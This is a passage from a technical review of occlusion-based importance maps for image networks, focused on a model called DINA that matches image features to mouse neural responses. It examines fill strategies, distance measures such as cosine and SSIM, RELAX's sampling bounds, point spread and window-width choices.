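D stays at 0 if as many scans switch from "tumour" to "healthy" as in the other direction, so it misses errors that cancel out. It can also rise for a legitimate reason, because "healthy" is a sensible answer when the mask covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues give a brain-scan example that avoids this second problem. Their network correctly finds a tumour in the full scan, but switches to "healthy" when black squares cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour in view. Across many scans, the drift towards "healthy" persisted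 even when the researchers did not cover the central squares, where tumours are most likely to be.

### MCal's linear correction

Sridhar and colleagues' remedy, MCal, leaves the network alone and adjusts its raw class scores (logits) with a linear formula:

R(z) = Wz + b

where z is the list of scores, W a matrix of weights and b a list of offsets. With the four classes of their brain-scan data, that makes only 20 numbers. To find them, the researchers record the class that the network predicts for each unaltered image, then adjust W and b until the corrected scores for the masked copy favour the same class. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no inferior local optimum in which the search could get stuck. Because the bias grows with the hidden area, they fit a separate correction for each share of the image hidden.

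Tests of MCal covered eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often left less bias than retraining the network or modifying its architecture, and it did not reduce accuracy. Using a single correction regardless of how much of the input was hidden usually did worse than retraining. On the brain scans, LIME and a related method, SHAP, gave better rankings after MCal's correction. The top-ranked squares, shown alone, preserved more of the network's original confidence.

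Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial distortion of the output. The drop in D is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because MCal trains on the classes of the unaltered images, which pulls the class shares back towards their original values. The improved rankings are stronger evidence, though they come from one dataset.

MCal corrects class scores and leaves the internal layers unchanged, so it doesn't repair comparisons of feature maps. DINA has no class scores to correct. An equivalent for DINA's 1,024 feature values would need over a million numbers. Worse, it would be trained to reproduce the original image's features, so a perfect correction would reduce every feature change to zero and leave no map.

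### Filling from a typical scene

A fill can look natural and still mislead if it resembles something that matters to the task. For example, some robot-arm networks treated the blurred spot as their target, which Dai and colleagues regard as a failure of the mapping method, not necessarily of the networks. They replaced the blur with an average image, which shows roughly what normally appears in each place. The average image also improved integrated gradients, a gradient method that needs a reference picture and often uses a black one.

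Replacing hidden pixels with those of an average image suits a fixed camera and a scene that changes little. Sarpong and Commey note that the average of ImageNet's pictures is a uniform grey, so an average of DINA's unrelated photographs would differ little from a constant fill.

Removing part of an image has a clearer meaning when researchers have assembled the image themselves. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) used datasets such as UrbanCars, where each image combines a car with a background and a second object. They could remove or replace one component and leave the car unchanged. An ordinary photograph has no such layers, and nobody knows what lay behind the hidden part.

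### Inpainting and the risk of restoring what was hidden

An inpainting model predicts the content of the hidden area from the visible surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen added this to the sliding occluder. They moved a 29 by 29 window across each photograph in steps of 3 pixels and had the model redraw the area beneath it.

In one example, a grey square over part of a freight car lowers the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. When an inpainting model fills the region instead, it completes the car, and the probability falls less. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute the smaller drop to the more realistic image. But the inpainting model has also put back part of what was hidden. If the classifier relies on a door and the inpainting model draws a new door, a low importance score is not evidence that the door was unimportant.

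With inpainting, the score reflects only the content that the surroundings don't predict. This problem is worse with smaller windows. A contour that runs through a spot 10 pixels wide is easy to continue, so a good inpainting model would restore it and the map would show almost nothing there. Picard and colleagues found that inpainting still involved a trade-off between removing information and keeping the image natural.

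The objection is weaker when the mask covers a whole object. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, removed harbour seals from drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska, and filled the gaps with ice or water. In 36 of 44 pictures, the detector found no seals. When they moved the original seals to 15 new backgrounds, the detector missed them in only 6.4% of the composites. The two tests together are good evidence that the detector relies on the animals and not on their surroundings.

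A third test, in which Aghakishiyeva and colleagues tried to replace the seals with boats, was harder to interpret. They got 20 plausible boats, and the detector labelled half of them as seals. The researchers suggest that the detector confuses the contours and textures of boats with those of seals. However, the inpainting model drew each boat inside a seal-shaped mask, so the boats may have kept some of the seals' outlines. Replacements that looked alike could also give opposite results.

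According to *Aligned Stable Inpainting* (2026), generative models sometimes insert unrequested objects when filling a hole, and fine texture around the hole can make this more likely. Even a fill that should be plain background can therefore contain an invented object, which would make that location look important on an importance map.

Computing time is another obstacle. Agarwal and Nguyen move their window through 66 by 66 positions per photograph, which would take almost 15 minutes at the 0.2 seconds they quote for one fill. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, for which they cite a figure of five days for 50,000 images on one processor. At that rate, the same number of positions would take more than ten hours.

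### Dropping tokens instead of filling

Vision transformers can process an image without a fill for the hidden region. Such a network cuts an image 224 pixels wide into 196 squares and converts each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the square's position. The later layers apply self-attention, which works on any number of tokens, so a researcher can delete the tokens of the hidden region and run the network on the rest.

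When Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for hidden regions, the transformer mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class, even with large parts of the image missing. The architecture explains part of this result, since the transformer also showed much less bias than ResNet-50 when they blacked out pixels in both. Deleting tokens instead of blacking out pixels reduced the bias further. Training a transformer with half its tokens missing hardly changed its behaviour, which suggests that an incomplete set of tokens is not an unusual input for it.

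Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, made importance maps by deleting one token at a time and recording the fall in the correct class's probability. They then compared the values inside and outside a box around the labelled object to find predictions that depended on watermarks or backgrounds. They argue that the method avoids missingness bias because it inserts no artificial values. Jain and colleagues' results make that plausible for transformers, but it isn't a general rule. Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost, a method for tabular data, could show more bias on two datasets when they used its built-in handling of missing entries.

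Token dropping would be hard to apply to DINA. The 3 by 3 kernels in its local stream need a complete grid, and a soft window isn't possible because a token is either present or absent. Comparing feature maps also requires a value at every location, and a deleted token leaves none.

### Choosing a fill for each image

Tokas and colleagues choose among several fills for each picture. Their method measures how far a network's output depends on a named concept, such as "smiling". It uses SigLIP, a network that represents pictures and text as vectors in a shared space, to find the parts of a picture that match the concept. It then makes up to seven copies, each with a different fill, and subtracts each copy's vector from the original's. It keeps the copy for which this difference is closest in direction to the concept's vector. This should favor a fill that hides the smile and changes little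 else.

The rule depends only on the direction of the change, so it can also select a fill that barely alters the picture. Different images can receive different fills, so part of the difference between their scores may come from the fills. On a collection of celebrity faces, the method's scores for one classifier had a rank correlation of 0.615 with reference values, compared with 0.319 for an older method. But the reference values came from blacking out the relevant regions, so the comparison can't show whether black is a good fill.

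DINA's maps involve no named concept, so this rule can't choose a fill for them. A simpler test would be to repeat the analysis with a fixed grey fill. Flat regions that matter for their brightness could then appear, and if a blob vanished, that would show its importance depended on the fill.

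## Measuring how much the features changed

A single occluder can raise some of the 1,024 values in DINA's feature map and lower others. To express the feature change as one number, a researcher has to choose a distance measure to compare the maps with and without the occluder, and different measures can rank the same feature changes in opposite orders.

### Four measures

Let h be the list of feature values from the original image and h′ the list from the occluded copy.

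- The drop in one unit's activation is hᵢ − h′ᵢ. It ignores every other unit.
- Half the squared difference is ½ Σ(hᵢ − h′ᵢ)². Greydanus and colleagues applied it to their network's action scores.
- The cosine distance is 1 − (h · h′) / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖), where h · h′ is the sum of the products hᵢh′ᵢ and ‖h‖ is the square root of the sum of the hᵢ². It depends only on the angle between the two lists.
- The last measure is 1 − SSIM. SSIM, short for structural similarity, comes from research on image quality and compares two maps window by window.

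Within each window, SSIM uses the means of the two maps (μ and μ′), their standard deviations (σ and σ′) and their covariance c. It multiplies three terms:

brightness = (2μμ′ + C₁) / (μ² + μ′² + C₁)

contrast = (2σσ′ + C₂) / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

structure = (c + C₂/2) / (σσ′ + C₂/2)

The final score is the average over all window positions. The constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. By convention they are (0.01L)² and (0.03L)², where L is the range of possible values.

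Wang and colleagues define a cosine and an SSIM version of the feature change for DINA, and use SSIM for the occlusion analysis in their main text. Their SSIM window is 3 by 3 cells.

### One grid, three changes

The example is a feature grid with 3 rows and 5 columns. Every value is 1 except in the middle row, which is 1, 5, 1, 3, 1. The table shows what happens when all the values halve, when the 5 falls to 3, and when everything moves one cell to the right, making the middle row 1, 1, 5, 1, 3. The single unit is the one that starts at 5, and both SSIM constants are 0.

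| Change | Drop in one unit | Half squared difference | 1 − cosine | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every value | 2.5 | 5.9 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Lower the 5 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Shift by one cell | 4 | 20 | 0.43 | 1.14 |

Halving every value in the grid leaves the cosine distance at zero, because the values, taken as a vector, still point in the same direction. Halving is a larger change than the local drop by the other measures. Which ranking is better depends on how the features are used afterwards. If DINA ranks pictures by the cosine between image and neural maps, as is usual after this kind of training, halving has no effect on retrieval, so a distance of zero is appropriate.

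All four measures give the shift the highest score, even though the grid still contains the same two peaks. The squared difference counts each peak twice, once where it disappeared and once where it reappeared. The total activity of the channel, which Zeiler and Fergus recorded, doesn't change. In DINA, one cell corresponds to a little over 4 pixels of the image, so an occluder that moves a response that far can produce a high feature change without removing the response.

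The left-hand 3 by 3 window, which contains only the 5, shows how SSIM separates the changes:

| Change | Brightness | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve every value | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Lower the 5 to 3 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Shift by one cell | 1 | 1 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

After the shift, the window has the same mean and spread, but its peak is in a different cell, so the covariance is negative and 1 − SSIM can exceed 1.

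SSIM also measures each change relative to the contrast of its own window. In the left-hand window, 1 − SSIM is 0.04 if the 5 drops by 1. In the right-hand window, it is 0.20 if the 3 drops by 1, nearly five times as much, although the squared difference is the same. An importance map made with SSIM therefore gives extra weight to changes in the faint parts of the feature map.

The constants limit this effect, but they depend on L, the range of possible values, and features have no natural range like the 0 to 255 of an 8-bit image. Wang and colleagues' formulas specify the window but not the constants. If L were 4, the range of values in this grid, the constants would hardly matter. If L were 255, they would be so large relative to the features that the score for lowering the 5 to 3 would fall from 0.13 to below 0.01, and a window's own contrast would make almost no difference.

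### Why small changes look even smaller

A DINA window hides so little of the image that most of the feature changes are probably small. For small changes, the cosine distance has a simple form. Split the change h′ − h into a part along h, with signed length a, and a part perpendicular to h, with length b. By Pythagoras, the cosine of the angle between h and h′ is

(‖h‖ + a) / √((‖h‖ + a)² + b²) = 1 / √(1 + t²), where t = b / (‖h‖ + a)

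For small t, 1/√(1 + t²) is close to 1 − t²/2. Since a is also small compared with ‖h‖,

1 − cosine ≈ b² / (2‖h‖²)

The cosine distance is therefore the squared perpendicular change divided by twice the squared length of the original feature list. The parallel part of the change, which only makes the whole map stronger or weaker, does not affect this distance.

In the example grid, ‖h‖² is 47. Lowering the 5 by 0.1 gives a cosine distance of about 0.00005, and lowering it by 0.2 gives about 0.0002, so doubling the effect quadruples the distance. By the same formula, a large value common to all the features makes the cosine distance less sensitive because it lengthens h. For example, adding 10 to every cell in both the original and changed grids shrinks the distance for lowering the 5 to 3 from 0.03 to 0.0009.

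The squaring can change which places pass a threshold. A place whose cosine distance is 0.6 of the maximum has √0.6, or about 0.77, of the maximum effect. Suppose that hiding each of four places changes the features by 10, 8, 7 and 5 units, measured perpendicular to h. As shares of the largest, the effects are 1, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and the distances are 1, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.25. DINA's threshold of 0.6 keeps three places when applied to the effects and two when applied to the distances.

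The same holds for half the squared difference, and for SSIM when changes are small. With the usual constants, the product of SSIM's contrast and structure terms equals

1 − v / (σ² + σ′² + C₂)

where v is the variance of the change within the window, which is a squared quantity. The loss in the brightness term is likewise proportional to the squared change in the mean. The figure of 0.77 is only approximate for a finished map, because each pixel averages the results of several overlapping windows. Still, squaring makes any map look more concentrated. Wang and colleagues conclude that a few separate places drive DINA's feature map, and part of that impression comes from the scale of the measure. Taking the square root of each feature change before building the map would test how large a part.

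The absolute size of the changes also matters. For the same picture, the maps from DINA's image tower and neural tower have an average SSIM between 0.655 and 0.757, depending on the mouse, so 1 − SSIM averages between 0.24 and 0.35. If the strongest occlusion changed the image tower's map by only 0.01 on the same scale, the change would be tiny compared with the mismatch between the towers. Rescaling every importance map to run from 0 to 1 hides the size of the changes, because a map with a peak of 0.01 then looks just like one with a peak of 0.3.

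### The missing sign

The drop in a single unit can be positive or negative. When the example grid shifts, the centre unit rises from 1 to 5, a drop of −4, which means the change removed something that had kept it low. The other three measures have no sign. Raising the 5 to 7 or lowering it to 3 gives the same half squared difference, 2. The cosine distances for these two changes are 0.01 and 0.03, but you can't tell from them whether the unit rose or fell.

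A map built from distances between feature maps can't show whether part of an image supports a response or suppresses it, since either can produce a high value. Class scores preserve this distinction because a negative occlusion difference identifies evidence against the class.

In their November 2025 study of game-playing agents, Beylier and colleagues first define the effect of a perturbation as a signed drop in the network's output. For their Gaussian-blur maps of the last hidden layer, which has 512 units in their Atari networks, they use half the squared difference instead. They add up the values over the pixels of each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average over 50 inputs. The result measures how much the layer depends on an object, but an object that excites the units can score the same as one that inhibits them. They use these maps mainly to check another method, layer-wise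 relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the layers.

A sign requires a reference. DINA has an obvious one, the neural map n that the mouse's response to the same picture produces. A signed feature change would be

cos(h, n) − cos(h′, n)

which is positive if hiding a region makes the image map match the neural map less well, and negative if it improves the match. This would also be closer to the question of which regions support the alignment between pictures and neural activity. For representations in general, Yarici, Kokilepersaud and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Representation Learning with Perceptual Components*, describe a related method called COCOA. Its user picks two sets of examples and asks which features make an image resemble one set but not the other.

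### RELAX

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, developed a general method for networks that output a list of features and no class. It covers the image with random masks of the kind that RISE uses. A mask value M is 1 where a pixel is visible and 0 where it is hidden, with intermediate values between. The importance of the pixel in row i and column j is

R_ij = E[s(h, h̄) · M_ij]

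where h̄ is the feature list of the masked image, s is the cosine similarity, and E is the average over all possible masks. In practice, RELAX averages over N random masks:

R̄_ij = (1/N) Σ s(h, h̄ₙ) · M_ij(n)

An occlusion map scores a pixel highly if hiding it changes the features, while RELAX scores a pixel highly if the features stay similar to the original ones when it is visible. Suppose an image has two regions, A and B, each visible half the time and independently of the other. The similarity to the original features is 1 with both visible, 0.9 with only A, 0.3 with only B, and 0 with neither. Then A scores (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475 and B scores (1 + 0.3)/4 = 0.325. A third region, masked in the same way but with no influence on the features, would still score 0.275, so a score above zero doesn't by itself mean that a pixel matters.

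Wickstrøm and colleagues say they chose the cosine because it has no settings to tune, many self-supervised networks train with it, and earlier work suggests that the direction of a feature list carries more meaning than its length. In the 2023 journal version, they also tried Euclidean distance on 100 images. On one of two photo collections, for a network trained with labels, the most important pixel lay on a labelled object in 72.7% of images with the cosine and 20.0% with Euclidean distance.

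They take this as evidence that direction matters more than length. But the formula needs a number that falls as the features change, and Euclidean distance rises. They don't explain how they converted the distance, and without a conversion the map would show the most important regions as the least important, which could also explain such a low score.

RELAX also estimates the uncertainty of each pixel's importance:

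Ū_ij = (1/N) Σ (s(h, h̄ₙ) − R̄_ij)² · M_ij(n)

The formula is meant to give a pixel's importance a high uncertainty when the similarity varies a lot among the masks that leave the pixel visible. It doesn't quite measure this, because R̄ averages over all masks, including those that hide the pixel, and so is well below the typical similarity. In the example above, A and B both get an uncertainty of 0.114, although the similarity varies from 0.9 to 1 when A is visible and from 0.3 to 1 when B is visible.

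The version Wickstrøm and colleagues used in their experiments avoids the problem. It updates the importance mask by mask and divides by the sum of the pixel's mask values instead of by N. A pixel's importance is then the average similarity when that pixel is visible, which is 0.95 for A and 0.65 for B. With many masks, the uncertainties approach 0.0025 for A and 0.1225 for B. A variant called U-RELAX sets a pixel's importance to zero if its uncertainty is above a cutoff, such as the image's median uncertainty.

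Wickstrøm and colleagues compared RELAX with gradient methods on ResNet-50 networks, using 1,000 photographs each from PASCAL VOC and MS COCO. With the network trained on labels, RELAX's most important pixel lay on a labelled object in 72.6% of images from one collection and 86.6% from the other, compared with 67.1% and 82.9% for the best gradient method. (The collections are swapped between the preprint and the journal version.) The gap was wider for SimCLR, a network that learned without labels, where RELAX reached 68.7% and 85.2% and the best gradient method reached 60.1% and 75.9%.

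These scores measure how closely a map matches human annotations of where the objects are. If a network relied on the background, a map that accurately showed this would score badly. The user study has the same limitation. For each of ten images, thirteen people chose the map that best matched how they would explain the image's important content. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, U-RELAX 29, the three gradient methods 21 combined, and random noise 1.

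Results were more mixed on a test of faithfulness, which compares the importance values with their effect on a separate classifier. In the journal version, the gradient-based method Grad-CAM scored 19.6 for the label-trained network, while RELAX scored 18.3 and U-RELAX scored 23.6. For SwAV, another network trained without labels, U-RELAX did worse than RELAX (18.3 against 21.3), so discarding uncertain pixels can make a map more or less faithful.

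### How many masks RELAX needs

Because RELAX samples its masks at random, its maps contain sampling error. Wickstrøm and colleagues prove that the error in a pixel's importance stays below t with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

They use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with a probability of 99%. But their own formula, with an error of t = 0.01 and a failure probability of δ = 0.01, requires 5.298/0.0002, or about 26,500 masks. With 3,000 masks, it only guarantees an error below √(5.298/6,000), or about 0.03. The journal version repeats both the formula and the incorrect figure.

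The mistake probably does little harm to the maps, since the bound assumes that similarities can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. When Wickstrøm and colleagues measured the error on ten images, using averages over ten runs of 10,000 masks as the reference, it was far below the bound. But the guarantee is too weak to be useful on its own. In one example from *REPEAT*, a follow-up by Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, the importance values of an entire image lie roughly between 0.79 and 0.81, a range narrower than the guaranteed error of 0.03. Yarici and colleagues use RELAX's formula to make separate maps for colour, shape and texture. They sample 8,000 masks, which lowers the guaranteed error only to 0.018.

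*REPEAT* (2024) revises the bound in its appendix, multiplying the required number of masks by the range of similarities that actually occur. On 1,000 photographs, the similarities ran from 0.5 to 0.84. The paper states that 1,258 masks are then enough for an error of 0.035 with a probability of 95%, which it describes as similar to RELAX's error. With a range of 0.34, however, the revised formula gives 512 masks. The stated number is close to the result for a range of 0.84. That range is the safer choice because each term in the average is a similarity multiplied by a mask value, which can be 0, so the product can be 0 even if the similarity never drops below 0.5.

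Fewer masks also mean less computing time. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) describe earlier ways of explaining representations as either inaccurate or slow, and instead train a second network to produce the explanation masks.

REPEAT's main criticism of RELAX is that it measures uncertainty about how important a pixel is, rather than about whether the pixel is important. Suppose a pixel counts as important if its value is above 2, and two pixels have values of 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2. RELAX gives the second a much higher uncertainty, but both are almost certainly above 2.

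REPEAT makes ten RELAX maps of the same image, thresholds each at its mean value, and records how consistently each pixel is above the threshold. The pixel's uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the share of maps in which it is above the threshold, weighted by its importance in each map. If the maps will be divided into regions, this is more relevant than how much a pixel's value varies, because it measures uncertainty about whether the pixel belongs to a region.

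## Building the map and choosing window width and stride

Each occluder position yields one feature change, but the map needs a value for every pixel, and most pixels lie under many overlapping windows. The rule for combining these changes affects the map's sharpness. The window's width can also change which parts of the image appear to matter.

### From feature changes to a map

Wang and colleagues give each pixel a weighted average of the feature changes from the windows that cover it. If Δ_k is the feature change at position k and G_k is the Gaussian window there, the map is

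R(x, y) = Σ_k Δ_k G_k(x, y) / (Σ_k G_k(x, y) + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A window counts most for the pixels near its centre. For example, suppose only two windows cover a pixel. One is centred on it and has a feature change of 0.10, and the other is centred 4 pixels away and has a feature change of 0.02. The weights are 1 and 0.61, so the pixel receives (0.10 + 0.61 × 0.02) / 1.61, or about 0.07. In DINA, a pixel well inside the image lies under about 150 windows.

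The last step rescales the map to run from 0 to 1:

R̂ = (R − min R) / (max R − min R)

In pseudocode, with a grid that starts at the first pixel, the procedure for one image I is:

```
h = features(I)
top, bottom = 0, 0                  # grids the size of the image
for y0 in 0, 2, 4, ..., 66:
    for x0 in 0, 2, 4, ..., 268:
        G = Gaussian at (x0, y0), sigma 4, zero outside the 25 x 25 window
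        m = mean of I under the window
        J = (1 - G) * I + G * m
        d = 1 - SSIM(h, features(J))
        top = top + d * G
        bottom = bottom + G
R = top / (bottom + epsilon)
map = (R - min(R)) / (max(R) - min(R))
```

Other researchers give each pixel the plain average of the scores of all the windows that contain it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) does this with a 5 by 5 window that moves one pixel at a time. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) uses 50 by 50 patches placed 25 pixels apart, so its map consists of 25 by 25 blocks, each with a uniform score. If the network depends on a single pixel, the block containing it gets the full score, the four blocks beside it get half, and the four diagonal ones get a quarter.

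Agarwal and Nguyen store one value per window position, without averaging, and enlarge the resulting 66 by 66 grid to the size of the image by interpolation.

DINA's averaging favours broad regions over isolated details. If the feature change stays at 1 while the window crosses a broad region, the pixels in the middle of that region receive an average of 1. If the network depends on a single pixel, the feature change reaches 1 only when the window is centred on that pixel. The average there is 1/2 if the feature change is proportional to the change in the pixel, and 1/3 if it is proportional to the square of that change. When an image contains both a broad region and an isolated detail of this kind, the detail falls below DINA's threshold of 0.6, even though hiding it changed the features just as much.

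### Computing cost

At a stride of 2, the window takes 4,590 positions on the 68 by 270 image, 34 down and 135 across. Wang and colleagues repeat the procedure five times "with identical parameters" and average the maps to make them more stable, so each image requires 22,950 network runs. For four mice with 280 test images each, the total is 25.7 million runs. A network that processes 1,000 images per second would need about seven hours.

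Averaging the five repeated maps adds nothing if the network is deterministic at test time, as most are, because the maps are then identical. Some networks randomly switch off units during training, but software normally disables this for testing. Repeating would help only if some randomness remained, and Wang and colleagues describe none in their method. The same number of runs could instead produce maps at five different window widths, or on five slightly shifted grids.

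Computing time often decides the stride. Agarwal and Nguyen found it too slow to move a window one pixel at a time across an image 224 pixels wide, and a stride of 3 cut the number of model runs to about a ninth. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) cites a perturbation method that can take hours for a single image. By contrast, Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a late feature map by their gradients, needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

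### How much the map blurs a single point

A point spread is the map that a single point-like feature would produce. For DINA, it follows from the two Gaussians in the procedure. Suppose the network depends on only one pixel, at position p:

1. A window centred at u changes that pixel in proportion to G, which falls off with the distance between u and p as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ.
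2. If the feature change is proportional to the pixel change, then plotting it against u gives the same Gaussian. Its variance is σ², or 16 for σ = 4.
3. The averaging step spreads each feature change over another Gaussian with a variance of 16. Variances add when one Gaussian blurs another, so the result has a variance of 32 and a standard deviation of 5.7 pixels.

If the feature change is proportional to the square of the pixel change, step 2 gives the square of a Gaussian, which has a variance of σ²/2, or 8. The total variance is then 24, so the standard deviation is 4.9 pixels. This is probably the better estimate for DINA, because cosine distance and SSIM both vary roughly with the square of the change when changes are small.

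The point spread limits how close two features can be before the map merges them. Let s be its standard deviation and d the distance between two equally important points. Each point has a height of about 1. Halfway between them, the two contributions add up to 2·exp(−d²/8s²). The points form separate regions only if this is below the threshold of 0.6, which requires

d > s · √(8 ln(1/0.3)) ≈ 3.1s

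The table gives the results in pixels for three window widths.

| Window width σ | Point spread, linear | Point spread, squared | Minimum separation, linear | Minimum separation, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 (DINA) | 5.7 | 4.9 | 18 | 15 |
| 8 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 35 | 30 |

Two details less than 15 to 18 pixels apart therefore count as one region in DINA's analysis, and even a single important pixel produces a blob of roughly 80 to 100 pixels. The feature map is finer, with cells a little over 4 pixels wide.

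The derivation assumes that the local mean stays the same as the window moves past the feature, that the two points affect different units, that both lie away from the image border, and that the lowest value in the map is close to zero before rescaling. Real features also have width, which adds to the blur. If one point is less than 0.6 times as important as the other, it falls below the threshold and disappears, however far apart the two points are.

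Omitting the averaging step would sharpen the map without extra computation, but it would also make the map rougher, because averaging smooths out small irregularities between neighbouring positions. If each window position had one value and the values in between were interpolated, as in Agarwal and Nguyen's maps, the point spread for σ = 4 would be 4 pixels (linear) or 2.8 pixels (squared), and the minimum separation would be about 12 or 9 pixels, respectively.

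### Stride and the network's own grid

Once the stride is smaller than σ, reducing it further adds little detail. With a stride of 4 and a squared measure, a point feature's peak is only about 1% higher when the feature lies on a grid position than when it lies midway between four of them. With a stride of 8, the peak is nearly five times as high on a grid position as it is midway, so the map would depend heavily on where the grid starts. By this calculation, DINA could use a stride of 4 and make 1,156 runs instead of 4,590.

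However, the image tower also has a grid. It reduces 68 rows of pixels to 16 rows of cells, or 4.25 pixels per cell, and the size of the feature change can depend on whether the occluder lies over the middle of a cell or over a boundary. With a stride of 4, the occluder's alignment with the cells shifts by only a quarter of a pixel per step, so it goes through one full cycle over the height of the image and about three and a half over the width. Any effect of alignment would appear on the map as a slow wave, which looks like a real difference between regions and is too broad for the averaging to remove.

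With a stride of 2, the occluder stops about twice in every cell, and the averaging evens out most of the effect. DINA's window is also smooth and wider than a cell, which should keep the effect small, while a hard square would make it worse. A stride of 2 is therefore reasonable, though shifting the grid by a random amount in each of the five repeats would have reduced the effect more reliably.

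### Image borders

Near the border, part of the window lies outside the image. A DINA window normally covers 625 pixels, but it covers only 325 when centred on an edge pixel and 169 when centred on a corner pixel. It therefore removes less of the image, and the local mean comes from fewer pixels. Hiding something at the border tends to produce a smaller feature change as a result, even if the network depends on it as much as on something in the middle.

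Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents edge pixels from getting low values just because fewer windows cover them. But an edge pixel's value still partly reflects its neighbours, because the windows covering it are all centred on it or further inside the image, on average about 3 pixels in.

These effects matter more for DINA than for most networks because its images are so short. About 41% of the pixels lie within 12 pixels of a border, so some of the windows centred on them extend beyond the image. A fairer comparison would leave out these pixels or extend the image before occluding it. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) pad the image with zeros so that the occlusion map is the same size as the original, though the added black border could have effects of its own.

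### Why window width changes the answer

A wider window blurs the map, and it can also hide things together that a narrow window hides only separately. Suppose two identical patches, A and B, produce the values a and b, both equal to 1, and hiding a patch sets its value to 0. The table shows how much three features fall when patches are hidden, and its last column is explained below.

| Feature | Hide A | Hide B | Hide both | Shapley value of each patch |
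|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Larger of a and b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Smaller of a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the feature is the larger of the two values, neither patch appears important with a small window, but both do with a window large enough to cover them together. When the feature is the smaller value, each patch scores 1, so the scores add up to 2 even though the feature is only 1.

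The difference comes from the interaction between the patches. The larger value equals 1 from A alone plus 1 from B alone, with an interaction of −1 for the overlap. The smaller value equals 0 from each patch alone, with an interaction of +1 for having both. Hiding A removes A's own part and the whole interaction, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 in the first case and 0 + 1 = 1 in the second. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) states that, in general, the score of an occluded patch includes all the interaction terms that involve its pixels.

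The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the interaction equally by averaging a patch's contribution over every order in which the patches could be added. For the larger value, A contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its average is 0.5. Sarpong and Commey describe occlusion as an estimate of the Shapley value from one of these cases, in which everything else is already visible. The full calculation is rarely feasible, since even 20 patches have over a million combinations.

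Sarpong and Commey add that the occlusion estimate is unbiased if the pixels inside the patch are independent of those outside it. That condition doesn't seem to be enough. Even if the brightness of A is statistically independent of the brightness of B, occlusion would give A a score of 0 instead of 0.5 when the feature is the larger of the two. The estimate is exact if the network adds the contributions of the patches without any interaction between them.

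A soft window can also put the importance in the wrong place. Suppose the two patches are small and 8 pixels apart, the feature is the larger of the two values, and each value is proportional to its patch's remaining contrast. A DINA window centred on A removes all of A but only 14% of B, so the feature falls by 0.14. A window centred midway between the patches removes 61% of both, so the feature falls by 0.61. The map therefore peaks between the patches, where the image may be empty. This may be common, because natural images contain many repeated elements, such as leaves, bricks and waves.

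### Comparisons of window sizes

Selvaraju and colleagues used square masks of six widths (10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels) to map the evidence for "tiger cat" in a photograph of a cat and a dog. They considered 35 pixels a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reaches almost the same conclusion about patches of 10 pixels. Both judgements are based on how the map looks, which is weak evidence of whether it is correct.

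The choice matters for *Grad-CAM*, which also uses occlusion maps as a standard for judging other methods. The paper describes Grad-CAM's maps as very similar to occlusion maps and as requiring orders of magnitude less computation. Over 2,510 photographs, however, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, which is low, though higher than for the three earlier methods tested (0.168 to 0.220). Some of the disagreement may come from the mask size, since a different size would have produced different occlusion maps.

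Patch size can have a large effect on the map. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods respond to their settings, tested patches 5, 17, 29, 41 and 53 pixels wide with a constant stride of 3. Maps tended to be blank when the patch was much smaller than the object, because hiding so little barely changed the class score. The sliding-patch method was more sensitive to patch size than two other methods were to their own settings. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows an example in which only the larger patches pick out the main subject.

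A blank map at least makes the problem visible, and DINA's rescaling would hide it. The problem is worse for narrow windows because, on evenly textured content, halving σ cuts both the sum of the squared pixel changes and a squared measure of feature change to about a quarter.

Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, faced the same trade-off with a network that detects depression from brain-wave recordings. They hid a quarter-second window of one channel at a time, with each window overlapping the next by half. They reason that a longer window could obscure local patterns, while a shorter one might not disturb patterns that extend over time. With 19 channels and two-second recordings, the analysis needs only 285 runs of the network per recording, so trying several window lengths would have taken little compute.

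In *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation* (2020), Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues tested whether deeper networks rely less on the background. They slid a grey patch across images 512 pixels wide in steps of 32 pixels. Their main analysis used a 128-pixel patch, and they repeated it with 64- and 256-pixel patches. Repeating the analysis at several sizes is good practice because a conclusion that holds at only one size may depend more on the window than on the network. Wang and colleagues give no reason for choosing σ = 4 and report no results at other widths.

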